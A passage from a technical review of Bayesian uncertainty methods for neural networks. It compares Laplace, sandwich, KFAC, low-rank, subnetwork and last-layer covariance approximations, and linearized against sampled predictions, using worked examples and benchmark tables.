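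Suppose training leaves the second weight in the two-axis example at zero. If the first weight is 0.5, the rule gives α = 3.85 and a variance of 0.26 along the second axis. If the first weight is 2, it gives α = 0.25 and a variance of 4. The size of the first weight therefore determines the variance of the unconstrained second weight, which is reasonable only if both weights come from the same prior.

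Out-of-distribution benchmarks rarely reveal a poorly chosen covariance. Sharma and colleagues varied the scale of the prior in a network that estimates the rotation angle of a digit, and the AUROC hardly changed unless the prior was very tight. With looser priors, changing the prior precision multiplies nearly all of the variance by the same factor, so the order of the scores, which determines the AUROC, barely changes.

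A very high prior precision does remove most of the contrast. At α = 1,000, the variances in the two-axis example are 0.0009 and 0.001. This can happen when users raise the precision to solve a different problem. Sharma and colleagues needed strong regularization to keep predictions accurate when sampling weights from a Laplace approximation, especially in classification. That regularization pushed the distribution toward a single point at the trained weights.

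### The sandwich estimator

A Laplace covariance describes which weights are plausible given one training set. The sandwich estimator instead estimates how much the trained weights would vary if someone drew a new training set and trained again. Nodet and George adapt two versions of it from linear regression.

Let F be the sum of g(xₙ)g(xₙ)' over the training set, without the prior. The homoscedastic version assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere and estimates it from the average squared residual, σ̂². It then sets

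S = σ̂²(F + αI)⁻¹ F (F + αI)⁻¹

where α is the strength of the penalty, which equals the prior precision when the noise variance is 1. The name comes from the F between two copies of the same inverse.

The second version allows the noise to differ between inputs. It uses the jackknife, which leaves out one training example at a time and records how the prediction changes. A linear model doesn't have to be retrained for this, because dividing an example's residual by one minus its leverage gives the residual it would have had if left out. Leverage measures how strongly an example pulls the fit toward its own label. The jackknife version replaces σ̂²F in the formula with the sum of g(xₙ)g(xₙ)' over the training examples, each term multiplied by that example's squared leave-one-out residual.

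Both versions give zero variance along a direction in which no training gradient has a component. In the two-axis example, the homoscedastic version gives 100/101² = 0.0098 along the first axis and, for any penalty, 0 along the second. The estimator measures how much the weights would vary across draws of the data, and the penalty returns the unconstrained weight to zero on every draw. The prediction may still be badly wrong, but that error counts as bias, which Nodet and George deliberately leave out because estimating it would require knowing the true function.

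Weakly constrained directions have the same problem. If the data supply a precision of λ along a direction, the Laplace variance is 1/(λ + α), while the homoscedastic sandwich with σ̂² = 1 gives λ/(λ + α)². The table uses a penalty of α = 1.

| Precision from the data | Laplace | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sandwich estimator therefore gives the same variance to a direction that the data determine well and to one that they barely touch.

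Nodet and George tested the estimators on groups of images they had deliberately made difficult. They randomly merged the classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST into two, removed one original class from the training set, and gave another random labels. They measured how well each score picked out test images from the removed class or the randomly labeled one. The table shows the average AUROC over five runs.

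| Data | Class to detect | Homoscedastic | Jackknife | Jackknife divided by homoscedastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Mislabeled | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Missing | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| MNIST | Mislabeled | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Missing | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratio identifies the mislabeled class almost perfectly. It is in effect an average of squared leave-one-out residuals, weighted toward the training examples that most influence the test prediction, so it measures how noisy the relevant training labels are. The ratio also predicted which wrong answers would become right after the researchers cleaned the labels and continued training, with AUROCs of 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.91 on MNIST.

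Neither estimator does nearly as well on the missing class, which is the closer analogue of an out-of-distribution input. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard deviation across runs was about 0.2, so some missing classes were much harder to detect than others. Under the exact formulas, the missing class can stand out only through directions that the remaining classes at least partly constrain.

### Making the matrix affordable

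For a network with 11 million weights, the full covariance matrix S would take up 500 terabytes, so every practical method simplifies it. The most extreme simplification, used in some work on very large models, replaces S with the identity matrix, as if the data had not constrained the weights at all.

Simplifying the matrix causes the largest errors when the data constrain a combination of weights instead of individual weights. Suppose the 100 training gradients in the two-axis example point along (0.71, 0.71), so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The next table shows the variance under common simplifications for two test gradients of length 1, with a prior precision of 1.

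| Method | Gradient along the sum | Gradient along the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| One block per layer, with the weights in different layers | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Low rank, other directions set to zero | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Low rank, other directions left at the prior | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Projection onto unconstrained directions | 0 | 1 |
| Subnetwork or last layer containing one of the weights | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

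The diagonal method keeps only the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix before inverting it. This computes each weight's uncertainty as if all the other weights were known exactly. Each weight then looks well determined, with a precision of 51, although both could change a lot as long as their sum stayed the same. The resulting error bar for the unfamiliar gradient is seven times too small.

Kronecker factoring, or KFAC, keeps one block of the matrix for each layer and ignores the entries that link different layers. Within a layer, each training example contributes the product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients with respect to its outputs. KFAC averages each small matrix over the training set and then multiplies the two averages. The result generally differs from the average of the products, and the difference can make unconstrained weights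 look constrained.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights. In 60 of 100 training examples, only input 1 is active and only output 1 affects the prediction. In the other 40, only input 2 is active and only output 2 affects the prediction. The data add a precision of 60 to the weight from input 1 to output 1, 40 to the weight from input 2 to output 2, and nothing to the two crossing weights, which connect input 1 to output 2 and input 2 to output 1. KFAC gives each crossing weight a precision of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, because it multiplies how often the input is active by how often the output affects the prediction, even though the two never happen in the same example. With a prior precision of 1, KFAC gives each crossing weight a variance of 1/(24 + 1) = 0.04, when it should be 1. An unfamiliar input that combines familiar parts in a new way would depend on these crossing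 weights.

Nodet and George use a refinement called EKFAC, which keeps the eigenvectors of the Kronecker product but recomputes the eigenvalues from the data. In this example it recovers the correct precisions of 60, 40, 0 and 0. It still ignores connections between layers. It also complicates the jackknife, because the leverage computed from an approximate matrix can exceed 1. They therefore cap the leverage at 0.9999, where the jackknife multiplies the residual by 10,000.

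### Low-rank methods and the unconstrained directions

In trained networks, a few eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are usually large and the rest fall off quickly. A low-rank method keeps only the k largest eigenvalues λᵢ and their eigenvectors uᵢ. Its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on what it assumes about the other directions.

A method that inverts only the part it kept sets the variance in every other direction to zero, which is the worst possible assumption for an unfamiliar input. Sharma and colleagues avoid this in their method, SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection). With the Gauss-Newton matrix written in terms of its eigenvectors, the variance becomes

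g'S g = (1/α)[|g|² − Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) × (uᵢ'g)²]

The formula starts from the prior variance, |g|²/α, and subtracts the reduction due to the data. Leaving out small eigenvalues makes this reduction too small, so the approximation can only overestimate the variance.

Finding the eigenvectors normally requires the full Fisher matrix, which is too large to store. SCOD multiplies this matrix by random matrices and keeps only the much smaller products, called a sketch. The sketch of a sum is the sum of the sketches, so SCOD can add up the training examples' contributions in a single pass and then recover approximate eigenvectors from the total. For an 11-million-weight network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, processing 30,000 images took less than half an hour, but memory limited SCOD to seven eigenvectors.

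SCOD's score is the expected change in the predicted distribution when the weights vary according to S. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the variance of the logit, so saturation of the sigmoid again lowers the score. A logit with a variance of 16 gives a score of 4 if its mean is 0, but only 0.04 if its mean is 6.

The table shows the AUROC for separating ordinary test inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The last column uses only the network's output. For classifiers, the score is the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The regression networks output no probabilities, so their score is the same for every input.

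| Training data and OOD data | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | KFAC Laplace | Ensemble of 5 | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine; white wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.870 | 0.500 |
| Rotated digit 2; other angles and digits | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.500 |
| Runway on a clear morning; other weather and times | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Digits 0 and 1; other digits and clothing | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
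| Digits 0 to 4; other digits and clothing | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10; TinyImageNet | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.920 | not tested | 0.922 |

SCOD is most useful for the three regression networks, which have no other measure of uncertainty. For the classifiers, its AUROC is at most about 0.013 higher than that of the network's own entropy, and with all layers on CIFAR-10 it is lower. SCOD also took 141 milliseconds per image there, compared with 11 for the network alone.

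A related method replaces every factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) with 1. The covariance becomes (1/α)(I − UU'), where the columns of U are the eigenvectors. This is a projection onto the null space, the set of directions in which the weights can move without changing the linearized network's predictions on the training data. In Bayesian terms, the method assumes the training labels are noise-free. The prior precision α only rescales the covariance, so it cannot affect the AUROC, but it entirely determines the size of the error bars.

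Storing k eigenvectors of a large network takes k times as much memory as the network. Sketched Lanczos reduces this by compressing each vector as soon as it is computed. The Lanczos algorithm produces the vectors one at a time and needs only the last three to continue. Because of rounding errors, the vectors don't stay perpendicular to each other, and the usual correction requires keeping them all at full length. Making the compressed vectors perpendicular instead provably gives nearly the same projection. The length each compressed vector needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

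In one comparison, each method could store only three vectors as long as the weight vector. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for separating MNIST digits from clothing was 0.94, against 0.84 for SCOD and 0.80 for a low-rank linearized Laplace approximation. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN house numbers, the figures were 0.76, 0.68 and 0.67. On the near OOD images of CIFAR-100, all three methods scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. For a network with 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet with some classes left out, the AUROC ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes.

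A more faithful covariance does not guarantee a better ranking of inputs by uncertainty. In the same experiments, with a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, sketched Lanczos had an AUROC of 0.26 on images of clothing, so the clothing usually got a narrower error bar than the digits. The low-rank Laplace approximation and SCOD did about as badly, at 0.27, while a diagonal Laplace approximation and an ensemble both reached 0.94. The length of the gradient is worth checking in such a case. The variance under a projection is at most |g|²/α, so an unfamiliar input with a short gradient gets a narrow bar whatever the gradient's direction.

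### Subnetworks

A subnetwork method treats some weights as uncertain and fixes the rest at their trained values. Raha and colleagues prove that this always underestimates the variance of the full linearized Laplace approximation, on average over inputs from the training distribution, and that adding weights to the subset can only reduce the gap.

For a given covariance matrix, the underestimate occurs at every input, familiar or not. Fixing a weight is equivalent to learning its exact value, and learning the value of one Gaussian variable never increases the variance of a sum that includes it. The proof is restricted to familiar inputs, so the average gap on unfamiliar ones could be much larger.

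The choice of weights matters a great deal. Raha and colleagues propose Gradient-Laplace, which keeps the weights with the largest average squared gradients over a reference dataset. If the reference data are the training data, this criterion favors weights that the data constrain. In the original two-axis example, a one-weight subnetwork would keep the first weight and give the unfamiliar input a variance of zero. Including shifted inputs in the reference set would help, if they are available.

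Their second method, Greedy-Laplace, first selects twice as many weights by the same rule and then repeatedly picks the one with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix. A large entry means that the weight has a small variance once the other weights are known, contrary to their description of the method as keeping the most variable weights. The method therefore also picks the first weight in the example. An older rule, which keeps the weights with the smallest diagonal entries, would choose the second weight and give the unfamiliar input its full variance of 1, but give familiar inputs none. A subnetwork that best reproduces the average variance on familiar inputs can therefore be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar ones.

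### The last layer alone

The most common subnetwork is the last layer. Its inputs are called features, and the gradient of a logit with respect to the last layer's weights is the vector of these features. Computing the variance therefore requires no derivatives through the rest of the network. In ReLU networks, uncertainty in this one layer can be enough to keep the confidence away from 1 as an input is scaled up. But a last-layer estimate detects an unfamiliar input only if the input's features are also unfamiliar. If the earlier layers map a strange input to the same features as an ordinary one, which is called feature collapse, the two inputs get identical logits and identical error bars.

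For example, suppose a network computes a × ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with trained weights a = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. All 100 training inputs are (1, 0), so the data don't constrain w₂. The noise variance and the prior precision are both 1. The last layer's only feature is the ReLU's output, which is 1 for both the training input (1, 0) and the distant input (1, 50). A last-layer estimate therefore gives both inputs a variance of 1/101, or about 0.0099.

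With all three weights uncertain, the variance at the familiar input is almost the same, 0.00995. But at the strange input, the derivative with respect to w₂ is 50, which adds 50² × 1 = 2,500 to the variance. The ReLU would cut off part of that spread, but even a small fraction of it would be enough to identify the input as unusual.

Using all the layers did not always work better in experiments. Sharma and colleagues got a higher AUROC from the last layers than from the whole network in five of their six tests. However, their "last layers" included at least two layers, one of them convolutional, and on CIFAR-10 the memory saved by using fewer layers let them keep 30 eigenvectors instead of 12.

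A separate test on CIFAR-10 held the sketch size fixed and varied only the layers SCOD used. The network had been trained on all ten classes, but SCOD processed images from only five. The final layer alone was best for detecting the other five classes, whose features the network had learned to separate. For house numbers and TinyImageNet, which the network had never seen, it was best to use more than the final layer but less than the whole network. Earlier layers evidently contain useful information about truly new images, but a sketch of limited size cannot represent all the layers accurately.

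Nodet and George compared using only the final layer with using the whole network to predict which CIFAR-10 test images a classifier gets wrong. For a ResNet, the homoscedastic estimator had an AUROC of 0.85 with all layers and 0.67 with only the last. The jackknife version fell less, from 0.86 to 0.82. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.88. For a vision transformer, the homoscedastic estimator had an AUROC of 0.75 with all layers and 0.68 with only the last, and the ensemble reached 0.80. These results show that using only the last layer discards information about difficult inputs, but because the test images were ordinary ones, they don't measure how much it discards about unfamiliar inputs.

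Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, try to recover some of the missing uncertainty without computing gradients for every test input. They use the training data to fit a matrix A that predicts the gradients of the earlier layers from the last-layer features, then calculate the variance as if this prediction were exact. The result is an ordinary last-layer estimate with the prior covariance of the last layer's weights changed from I to I + A'A. They prove that this variance is never lower than the standard last-layer variance, and they report better uncertainty estimates in tests that include out-of-distribution detection.

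In the example with three weights, the new prior variance is 2 instead of 1, which raises the variance of the familiar input from 0.0099 to 0.00995, exactly the full network's value. The strange input (1, 50) also gets 0.00995, although the full network gives it more than 2,500. The matrix A describes how gradients and features relate on the training data, where the derivative with respect to w₂ was always zero. The estimate still depends on the input only through its last-layer features, so it gives the same variance to any two inputs with the same features.

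## Predicting with the linearized network or the original one

There are two ways to make predictions from the same Gaussian over the weights. Linearized Laplace passes it through the linear expansion of the network. Sampled Laplace draws weight vectors from it, runs the original network with each one and averages the resulting probabilities. When all the weights are uncertain, sampled Laplace usually predicts much worse, and sometimes no better than guessing, even though it skips the linear approximation.

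Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, trained a convolutional network that classified 80.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, then computed a KFAC covariance for its weights. Accuracy was 81.4% with linearized Laplace but fell to 21.7% with sampled Laplace. Researchers call this underfitting because the sampled weight vectors no longer fit even the training data.

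When only the last layer's weights are uncertain, the linearized network and the original one give the same distribution, because the logits are linear in those weights.

### Why the Gaussian belongs to the linear model

The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the part of the exact curvature that multiplies each example's residual by the network's second derivatives. Immer and colleagues point out that this part would be zero if either the residuals or the second derivatives were all zero. Zero residuals are unrealistic and would be a sign of overfitting. The second derivatives are zero in any model that is linear in its weights.

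The Gauss-Newton matrix plus the prior precision is the exact curvature for the linearized network. Immer and colleagues conclude that computing S this way in effect replaces the network with its linearization, so predictions should use the linearization too. In regression with Gaussian noise, the distribution of the linear model's weights is exactly Gaussian with covariance S, but in classification the Gaussian is still an approximation because the softmax is nonlinear.

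Strictly, the Gaussian should also be centered at the linear model's own most probable weights, which differ from the trained weights if training stopped before reaching a minimum. The linear model's loss is convex, so an optimizer can reliably find its minimum. On a small dataset of digits, Immer and colleagues improved the linearized predictions by refitting the Gaussian within the linear model. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) found that early stopping, stochastic optimization and normalization layers cause problems when using linearized Laplace to set the prior precision. After resolving these problems, he applied the method to a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet, without assuming that any weights were independent.

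This argument shows that the Gaussian and the linear model are consistent with each other, but not that the linear model behaves like the network. For example, Immer and colleagues fit a logit of the form 5 tanh(wx + b) to labels that switch from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a nearly exact sampling method, gave a lopsided distribution of plausible slopes w, with no mass below zero. The Gaussian is symmetric, so it puts some probability on negative slopes.

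Suppose the trained weights are w = 1 and b = 0, and a draw from the Gaussian has w = −0.5. At x = 3, the original network's logit drops from 4.98 to −4.53, and the probability of class 1 from 0.99 to 0.01. The linear expansion gives a logit of 4.75 and a probability of 0.99, because the tanh is almost flat at the trained weights. The expansion is completely wrong about the network at w = −0.5, but the data rule out that value, and the slopes they allow would give a probability of about 0.99. The Gaussian is too wide and the expansion is too flat, and these errors largely cancel. In the researchers' experiment, the linearized prediction closely resembled the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

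### Early comparisons

The advantage of linearization first appeared in regression. Immer and colleagues credit Foong and colleagues (2019) with finding that linearized Laplace could match or beat mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, and that it gave better uncertainty estimates in gaps between clusters of training data. A straight-line fit can't do this, because its error bar is narrowest in the middle of the data even if there are no observations there. But a network's parameter gradients are nonlinear in the input, so the gradient in a gap can point in a direction that neither cluster constrains. These gaps lie between training examples, so the finding is only weak evidence about inputs far outside the training data.

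Immer and colleagues extended the comparison to classifiers. The next table shows their results for two convolutional networks. The negative log-likelihood is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30. The AUROC measures how well the entropy of the predicted probabilities separates clothing from MNIST digits, or CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers.

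| Training data | Prediction | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Trained weights only | 91.4% | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sampled | 84.4% | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.945 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sampled, damped | 91.2% | 0.265 | 0.024 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linearized | 92.3% | 0.244 | 0.012 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained weights only | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
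| CIFAR-10 | Sampled | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled, damped | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearized | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

Some of these measures can look good even when a model underfits. On CIFAR-10, sampled Laplace has a calibration error of only 0.095, because a classifier that is right a fifth of the time and gives its top class a probability of about a fifth is well calibrated. On Fashion-MNIST, it has a much higher AUROC than the trained weights alone, even though its probabilities for ordinary clothing are poor. Sampled Laplace's accuracy and log-likelihood on ordinary test data are therefore worth checking before an out-of-distribution score.

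The damped version comes from earlier work by Ritter, Botev and Barber. Adding the prior precision α to KFAC's product of two matrices would destroy the product form, so damping adds √α to each matrix. Consider a direction in which their eigenvalues are 100 and 0, with α = 1. The correct precision is 100 × 0 + 1 = 1, but damping gives (100 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 101, so the variance drops from 1 to 0.0099. Damping makes sampled Laplace usable by removing much of the variance in the unconstrained directions, but predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend on those directions. On CIFAR-10, the damped version was slightly worse at detecting house numbers than the trained weights alone.

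Linearized Laplace had a better log-likelihood than sampled Laplace on all eight small datasets, but it beat the trained weights alone on only three. It trailed the trained weights most on the digits dataset, where the trained weights had a negative log-likelihood of 0.094, linearized Laplace 0.250 and sampled Laplace 0.875. Refitting the Gaussian reduced the linearized figure to 0.150.

### Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

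*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) explains underfitting geometrically. In the paper, a reparameterization is a change of weights that leaves the network's function the same. For example, a network with output a × ReLU(bx) computes the same function if a doubles and b halves. The positive pairs with ab = 1 form a curve, and they all fit any dataset equally well. The Gaussian spreads along a straight line that touches this curve at the trained weights, so it includes many pairs whose product is not 1.

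Suppose 100 training examples all have x = 1 and their labels average 1.01. The noise variance and the prior precision are both 1. The trained weights are then a = 1 and b = 1, and the parameter gradient is (1, 1). The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference, so the variance is 1/201 along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and 1 along (0.71, −0.71). The table shows what happens as the weights move away from their trained values along this second direction.

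| a | b on the straight line | Original output at x = 1 | Linearized output at x = 1 | b on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Moving one standard deviation along the line gives a = 1.71 and b = 0.29, where the original network outputs only 0.5. Averaged over the whole Gaussian, the original network predicts 0.57 ± 0.57 for an input that appears 100 times in the training data. The linearized network predicts 1.00 ± 0.10, which is about right.

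More data of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 examples, the variance along the unconstrained direction is still 1, and the original network's average prediction is still 0.56. Raising the prior precision to 100 after training would bring the average back to 0.997, but only by cutting the variance in every unconstrained direction to 0.01. Roy and colleagues note that raising the precision this way can shrink the uncertainty in the predictions almost to zero.

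The Gaussian also depends on which of the equivalent weight vectors training returns. If training returned a = 2 and b = 0.5, the function would be the same, but the average prediction of sampled Laplace would be 0.77 instead of 0.57. The linearized prediction would still be 1.00 ± 0.10.

The problem grows with the number of unconstrained directions. If the data constrain 2,000 directions of a network with 44,000 weights and the prior precision is 1, a typical draw lies about √42,000 ≈ 205 units from the trained weights. To second order, the network's average output shifts by half the trace of H(x)S, where H(x) is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Even if each of the 42,000 unconstrained directions contributes very little to the trace, together they can shift the average output substantially.

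Roy and colleagues tested the explanation on a small network fitted to a sine curve. They split each draw from the Gaussian into parts along the constrained and unconstrained directions, and traced the underfitting to the unconstrained part. They also computed the Gauss-Newton matrix from varying numbers of MNIST images. Sampled weights fit the training data better as the matrix constrained more directions. This result is weaker evidence, because extra images also reduce the variance in directions that were already constrained.

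Moving the weights along some unconstrained directions, however, preserves the predictions only on the training inputs. For a line y = a + bx with all its data at x = 1, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 changes nothing at x = 1 but lowers the prediction at x = 10 by 9. Error bars for unfamiliar inputs should include this uncertainty, so removing all the unconstrained directions is not a good solution.

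### The covariance matters for the comparison

Linearization prevents underfitting only if the large variances in S lie in directions orthogonal to the training gradients. The full Gauss-Newton matrix guarantees this because it is built from those gradients, but a diagonal approximation doesn't. In the two-weight example, the diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101, and both methods then predict 1.00 ± 0.14.

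In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave. They tuned the prior precision in four ways, two of which also tuned the noise variance. The table shows the range of the negative log-likelihood across the four.

| Covariance | Linearized | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.51 to 1.44 | 2.12 to 4.36 |
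| Low rank, other directions left at the prior | 0.50 to 1.38 | 2.39 to 2.87 |
| Diagonal | 0.77 to 2.58 | 1.02 to 2.54 |
| Last layer only | 0.45 to 1.53 | 0.54 to 1.83 |

With the full or low-rank covariance, linearized Laplace was better under every way of tuning. With the diagonal covariance, each method was better in two of the four cases. The two methods should agree in the last row, so the differences there, of up to 0.3, give an idea of the noise. They presumably come from random sampling and separate tuning.

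### Laplace diffusion

Roy and colleagues also propose a way to keep the original network and avoid underfitting. Their method, Laplace diffusion, replaces one long straight step from the trained weights with a series of short ones. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the Gauss-Newton matrix at the current weights, and find its k largest eigenvalues λ and their eigenvectors.
2. Add random noise along those eigenvectors, with a variance proportional to 1/(λ + α).
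3. Move to the new weights and repeat.

Each step recomputes the matrix, so the directions of the noise change as the curves of equivalent weights bend. The end point is one draw, and the method averages the original network's predictions over 20 draws. In this account, linearized Laplace is a crude, single-step version of the diffusion. The diffusion takes more computation because it finds the eigenvectors again at every step of every draw, while the other two methods find them only once.

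Roy and colleagues tested it on a 44,000-weight network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a 270,000-weight network for CIFAR-10. The first table shows the results on ordinary test images.

| Data | Measure | Trained weights only | Sampled | Linearized | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 0.988 | 0.146 | 0.926 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | Negative log-likelihood | 0.042 | 3.812 | 0.306 | 0.042 |
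| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.098 | 0.862 | 0.906 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Negative log-likelihood | 0.279 | 4.507 | 0.423 | 0.275 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.913 | 0.717 | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative log-likelihood | 0.333 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 0.345 |

The paper's main table gives the diffusion a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST, which is impossible for a classifier that gets 9.4% of the images wrong. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total, so the average must be at least 0.065. The appendix gives 0.275. The paper's expected calibration errors also can't follow the usual definition. On MNIST, the diffusion had an average confidence of 0.988 and an accuracy of 0.987, so the usual calibration error could be at most 0.025, but the paper reports 0.137.

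The second table shows the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and KMNIST contains Japanese characters.

| Training data and OOD data | Trained weights only | Sampled | Linearized | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST; Fashion-MNIST | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.909 |
| MNIST; EMNIST | 0.634 | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| MNIST; KMNIST | 0.938 | 0.482 | 0.790 | 0.929 |
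| Fashion-MNIST; MNIST | 0.757 | 0.495 | 0.625 | 0.759 |
| Fashion-MNIST; EMNIST | 0.730 | 0.503 | 0.628 | 0.741 |
| Fashion-MNIST; KMNIST | 0.743 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.687 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10; SVHN | 0.878 | 0.599 | 0.854 | 0.862 |

The diffusion clearly avoids underfitting, but its predictions are only about as good as those of the trained weights alone. Its AUROC is higher than theirs in four of the eight comparisons and lower in the other four. The small differences mean little, because the figures for the trained weights come from a second set of runs in the appendix, where the diffusion's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.889 instead of 0.905.

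Linearized Laplace does worse than the trained weights alone in every row of both tables, but it did better on both image datasets in Immer and colleagues' earlier experiments. One likely reason is that Immer and colleagues tuned the prior precision separately for each method, while Roy and colleagues tuned it for sampled Laplace and used the same value for the other two to make the comparison as direct as possible. The tables therefore don't show how well linearized Laplace can do.

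The tables also don't show that the diffusion works because it follows the curves. The diffusion adds noise only along the k constrained directions, whereas both of its competitors also add the full prior variance along all the others. In the two-weight example, one straight step that leaves out the unconstrained direction already gives 1.00 ± 0.10 with the original network. Separating the two effects would require another column in the tables, for a straight Gaussian restricted to the same k directions.

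Leaving out the unconstrained directions also removes uncertainty that predictions on unfamiliar inputs should have. Consistent with this, the diffusion's average confidence across the eight out-of-distribution datasets was only 0.01 to 0.04 lower than that of the trained weights alone. On Fashion-MNIST images, for instance, the MNIST network's average confidence was 0.85 with the trained weights alone and 0.81 with the diffusion.

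### What good linearized predictions imply

These experiments suggest that the network is not close to linear in its weights across the width of the Gaussian, even though the linear approximation works well. If it were, linearized and sampled Laplace would give nearly the same predictions, but on MNIST linearized Laplace had an accuracy of 93% and sampled Laplace had 15%. The formula g(x)'S g(x) therefore gives the variance of the linear model's output, which can be very different from the variance of the original network's output under the same Gaussian.

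On familiar inputs, we can use test data to check whether the linear model and its Gaussian work well together. Errors that cancel on those inputs may not cancel far from the data. Suppose the hidden unit in the two-weight example also receives a second signal, x₂, so the output is a × ReLU(bx₁ + x₂). All the training examples have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, as before. At the unfamiliar input (0, 1), the output is a.

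Linearized and sampled Laplace both predict 1.00 ± 0.71 there, because the output is linear in a. They also give an 8% chance that the output is negative, although the data practically rule out a negative a. Integrating over the pairs of weights that the data and the prior allow gives about 1.10 ± 0.48, so the two methods agree on an error bar that is almost 50% too wide. Their agreement shows that linearization adds no error at this input, but not that the Gaussian approximation is accurate.

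Poor results for linearized Laplace can be equally misleading. In a regression experiment from *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, sampled Laplace pulled the average prediction away from the data, and linearization corrected this. But the linearized 95% intervals contained only about 75% of held-out observations with 100 training examples and about 40% with 1,000. The covariance allowed uncertainty in at most 50 directions, and the paper describes the linearized distribution as under-resolved.

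Noise in the observations may explain most of the shortfall. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but the intervals appear to include only the uncertainty about the weights. With 50 directions and 1,000 examples, the average variance at the training inputs can be at most 0.01 × 50/1,000, which gives an error bar of 0.022. An interval of two such error bars on each side would contain only about a third of the observations even if the network's predictions were exactly right. With 100 examples, the same calculation gives 84%. Testing whether the linear approximation is at fault would require either including the noise in the intervals or comparing them with the true function instead of noisy observations.

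## Measuring the error of the linear approximation at a given input

The error of the linear approximation varies between inputs because the gradient and curvature of the network's output with respect to the weights depend on the input. A user can estimate the error at a given input by comparing the linear and actual outputs, by refitting the network, or by drawing nearly exact samples from the posterior over the weights. Some of these checks test only the linear expansion, while others also test the Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

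### The second-order term

The linear expansion drops the second-order term ½δ'H(x)δ, where δ is the change in the weights, w − ŵ, and H(x) holds the output's second derivatives with respect to them. When δ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S, this term shifts the average output by ½tr(HS), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It also raises the variance:

variance of f(x; w) ≈ g'Sg + ½tr(HSHS)

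The linear and quadratic terms are uncorrelated because their product contains only odd powers of δ, so their variances add. If the output is exactly quadratic in the weights, the linear approximation can therefore only underestimate the variance.

The weight covariance S appears twice in the extra variance and once in the linear variance, so doubling the standard deviation of every weight multiplies the extra variance by 16 and the linear variance by 4. Curvature matters only in directions where the weights are uncertain, so a sharply curved direction that the data determine precisely adds little to the extra variance.

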